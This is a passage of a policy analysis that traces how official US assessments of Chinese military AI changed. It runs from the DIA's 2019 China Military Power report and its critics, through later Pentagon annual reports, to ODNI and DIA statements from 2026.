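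One critic did bring up AI. *Pentagon's report is just a pop-up advertisement*, an article by Li Zheng for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, argued that DIA had exaggerated China's strength by describing rapid progress in nanotechnology, quantum communications, space technology and AI. Li, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, wrote that these fields were advancing everywhere and that the United States was the more aggressive military user of AI. He cited Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help drones identify targets.

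Project Maven is a reasonable example, because it was a named American program with a military task and DIA had described nothing comparable in China. But Li Zheng misread the passage he was criticizing. The four fields he names all appear in DIA's list, on page 49, of disciplines China wanted to develop. That passage doesn't say China had made rapid progress in AI. Li was an early example of someone treating the list as a judgment about Chinese AI, and he did so as a critic who wanted to downplay the threat.

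He also accused DIA of deliberately ignoring China's opposition to the militarization of outer space. That is wrong too, because DIA wrote, in a passage that SpaceWatch.Global quotes, that the PLA was strengthening its space capabilities "despite its public stance against the militarization of space".

Detailed reviews of the DIA report by specialists are hard to find. In May, Erickson (2019), who studies China's navy at the US Naval War College, reviewed the new edition of the Pentagon's annual report at length in *The Pentagon Reports*. He observed that Pentagon publications are usually strong on things that can be counted but rarely offer unique insight into Chinese strategy and doctrine. The same criticism fits the DIA report.

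### Did later reports draw on it?

A citation of DIA's report for a claim about AI would be the clearest evidence that it influenced later views of Chinese AI. A citation for the number of Chinese submarines wouldn't show that influence. Distinctive wording repeated without a citation would be weaker evidence. Agreement alone would be very weak evidence, because DIA had itself relied on earlier annual reports, and offices in one department can reach the same view from the same intelligence.

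The Office of the Secretary of Defense published its annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2019* (2019), in May 2019, less than four months after DIA's report. Its pages on science and technology discuss AI without citing DIA. They could still have drawn on DIA's work, since their discussion of AI names Chinese plans, laws and companies but no American assessments.

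The wording doesn't show that the Office of the Secretary of Defense borrowed from DIA either. Both reports contain "period of strategic opportunity" and "comprehensive national power", but these are translations of Chinese Communist Party phrases. Both use "civil-military integration", which was a common translation at the time. Both also draw on the Thirteenth Five-Year Plan, but DIA used it to support a list of disciplines. The office quoted the plan's call for "majorly influential disruptive technologies", so it seems to have consulted the plan directly.

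The two reports also agree on China's real military spending in 2018, as one would expect from two parts of the same department, but that has nothing to do with AI.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense described China's 2017 national AI plan and listed possible military uses of AI and advanced robotics, including surveillance, drone swarms and lethal autonomous weapons. DIA's survey doesn't discuss the plan or include such a list, so the office must have got this material elsewhere.

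The Secretary of Defense's office also had its own reason to cover the subject, because the law behind its annual report requires the Secretary to address the "current and probable future course" of the PLA's military technology. The office had begun work before DIA finished adding information to its own report. The annual report records preparation costs in fiscal years 2018 and 2019, and fiscal 2018 ended in September 2018, when DIA was still adding information.

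The Defense Department treated its annual report on China, rather than the DIA survey, as its main statement on the subject. When Randall Schriver, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the region, presented the annual report on 2 May 2019, he called it "our authoritative statement" on how the department viewed the Chinese military, so an official who wanted the department's position would presumably have looked there.

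Three other bodies wrote about Chinese military AI for American lawmakers in these years: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the Congressional Research Service, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in 2021. It is unclear whether any of them cited DIA's report for its material on AI. They could easily have cited it only on ships, missiles, space or budgets, which would not show that it influenced their views on AI. Its material on AI consisted of only the two lists, so a citation of either would be evidence of a small influence. The US-China commission also had a much better source, since Kania testified to it about Chinese military AI in June 2019.

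DIA's analysts may also have shaped later reports through meetings and classified work. The agency would have had that influence even without publishing *China Military Power*.

### How the official view of Chinese military AI changed

The 2019 annual report still treated AI as one emerging technology among many. Its executive summary does not mention AI and, like the 2018 edition, describes a PLA preparing for "informatized local wars". The Office of the Secretary of Defense presented the military uses of AI as potential, but judged that the PLA "would likely quickly benefit" from any Chinese breakthrough with military value, because of civil-military integration and China's willingness to deploy new technology at scale. That is a strong assumption, given the mixed results of civil-military integration.

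The Pentagon's annual report on China discussed intelligentized warfare by September 2020 at the latest. According to C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new intelligentized approach to warfare, says Pentagon* (2020), the Pentagon wrote that China saw AI, cloud computing, big data, quantum information and unmanned systems as driving a shift to this kind of war. Chinese leaders expected future combat to require militaries to process information and make decisions faster.

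The most likely reason for this emphasis is that the Chinese government had started using the idea in its July 2019 defense white paper. DIA's report doesn't contain the term, so the Pentagon can't have taken it from there.

Press coverage made the 2020 edition sound more definite. Defense One's *China Rapidly Increasing Nuclear, Naval, and Next-Gen Tech, Pentagon Warns* (2020) reported that China was embedding AI "across everything that it does", which is a much stronger claim than that Chinese leaders believe AI is changing war. The article also noted that the American military was embracing AI too.

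In 2020 the Chinese Communist Party announced a new milestone for the PLA in 2027. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (2021) wrote that this was "broadly understood" to mean networking the PLA's capabilities for intelligentized warfare. If the PLA succeeded, Beijing could have more credible military options against Taiwan. The phrase "broadly understood" leaves unclear who understood the goal this way and how much of it the party had spelled out.

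The Pentagon's annual report of 23 December 2025 still appears to be the newest as of early December 2026. The gap isn't surprising, since the 2025 edition came out later in the year than any before it. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, describes its theme as disruption alongside progress. Xi had removed many senior officers, and investigations had disrupted weapons purchases, yet the PLA kept moving toward its 2027 goal. In Erickson's reading, the Pentagon now described that goal mainly as a set of capabilities for coercing or fighting Taiwan and any American and allied forces that came to its aid.

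Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) led with the danger to the American homeland. Erickson also warns that many of the edition's facts are current only to late 2024 or early 2025. That may matter little for aircraft carriers, which take years to build, but it matters more for AI, which changes quickly.

In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". It said China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, and is using its large talent pool, extensive data and government funding to spread the technology quickly. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described this as a shift from treating AI as a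 technical subject to treating it as a strategic one.

These statements are about national competition and contain little about the PLA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence notes that militaries have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, but it does not name China's as one of them. In its section on China, it mentions AI only as an area where Beijing wants to depend less on the United States.

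Adams's statement for DIA is the better comparison with 2019, because it comes from the same agency and is mostly about military power. He wrote that AI "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare", because it could improve everything from command and electronic warfare to logistics and equipment design. In US intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a likelihood of about 95 percent or more. This is a large change from seven years earlier, when DIA put AI in two lists. But the estimate is about AI's importance in general, and Adams gives no such estimate of how good China is at using it.

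On China, he wrote that Beijing seeks to dominate AI and several other technologies, and that it has prioritized building a military-civil fusion system, in which arms makers, military research organizations, universities and commercial companies supply the PLA with advanced technology. He described the PLA as "striving to integrate" such technology. His only concrete example of AI-enabled weapons in combat is Russian drones that have used limited AI to navigate and detect targets in Ukraine since 2023.

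Adams also identified advanced chips as a bottleneck. The United States and its allies still led in designing and making them. Export controls were slowing China, but it was still narrowing the gap by using older equipment in less efficient ways and exploiting loopholes in the rules.

Neither the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) nor DIA explicitly gave AI a role in its 2026 assessment of a war over Taiwan. ODNI judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027, and that Chinese officials recognized that a landing would be extremely difficult. DIA discussed blockades, missile strikes and the seizure of small islands, much as an analyst might have done in 2019.
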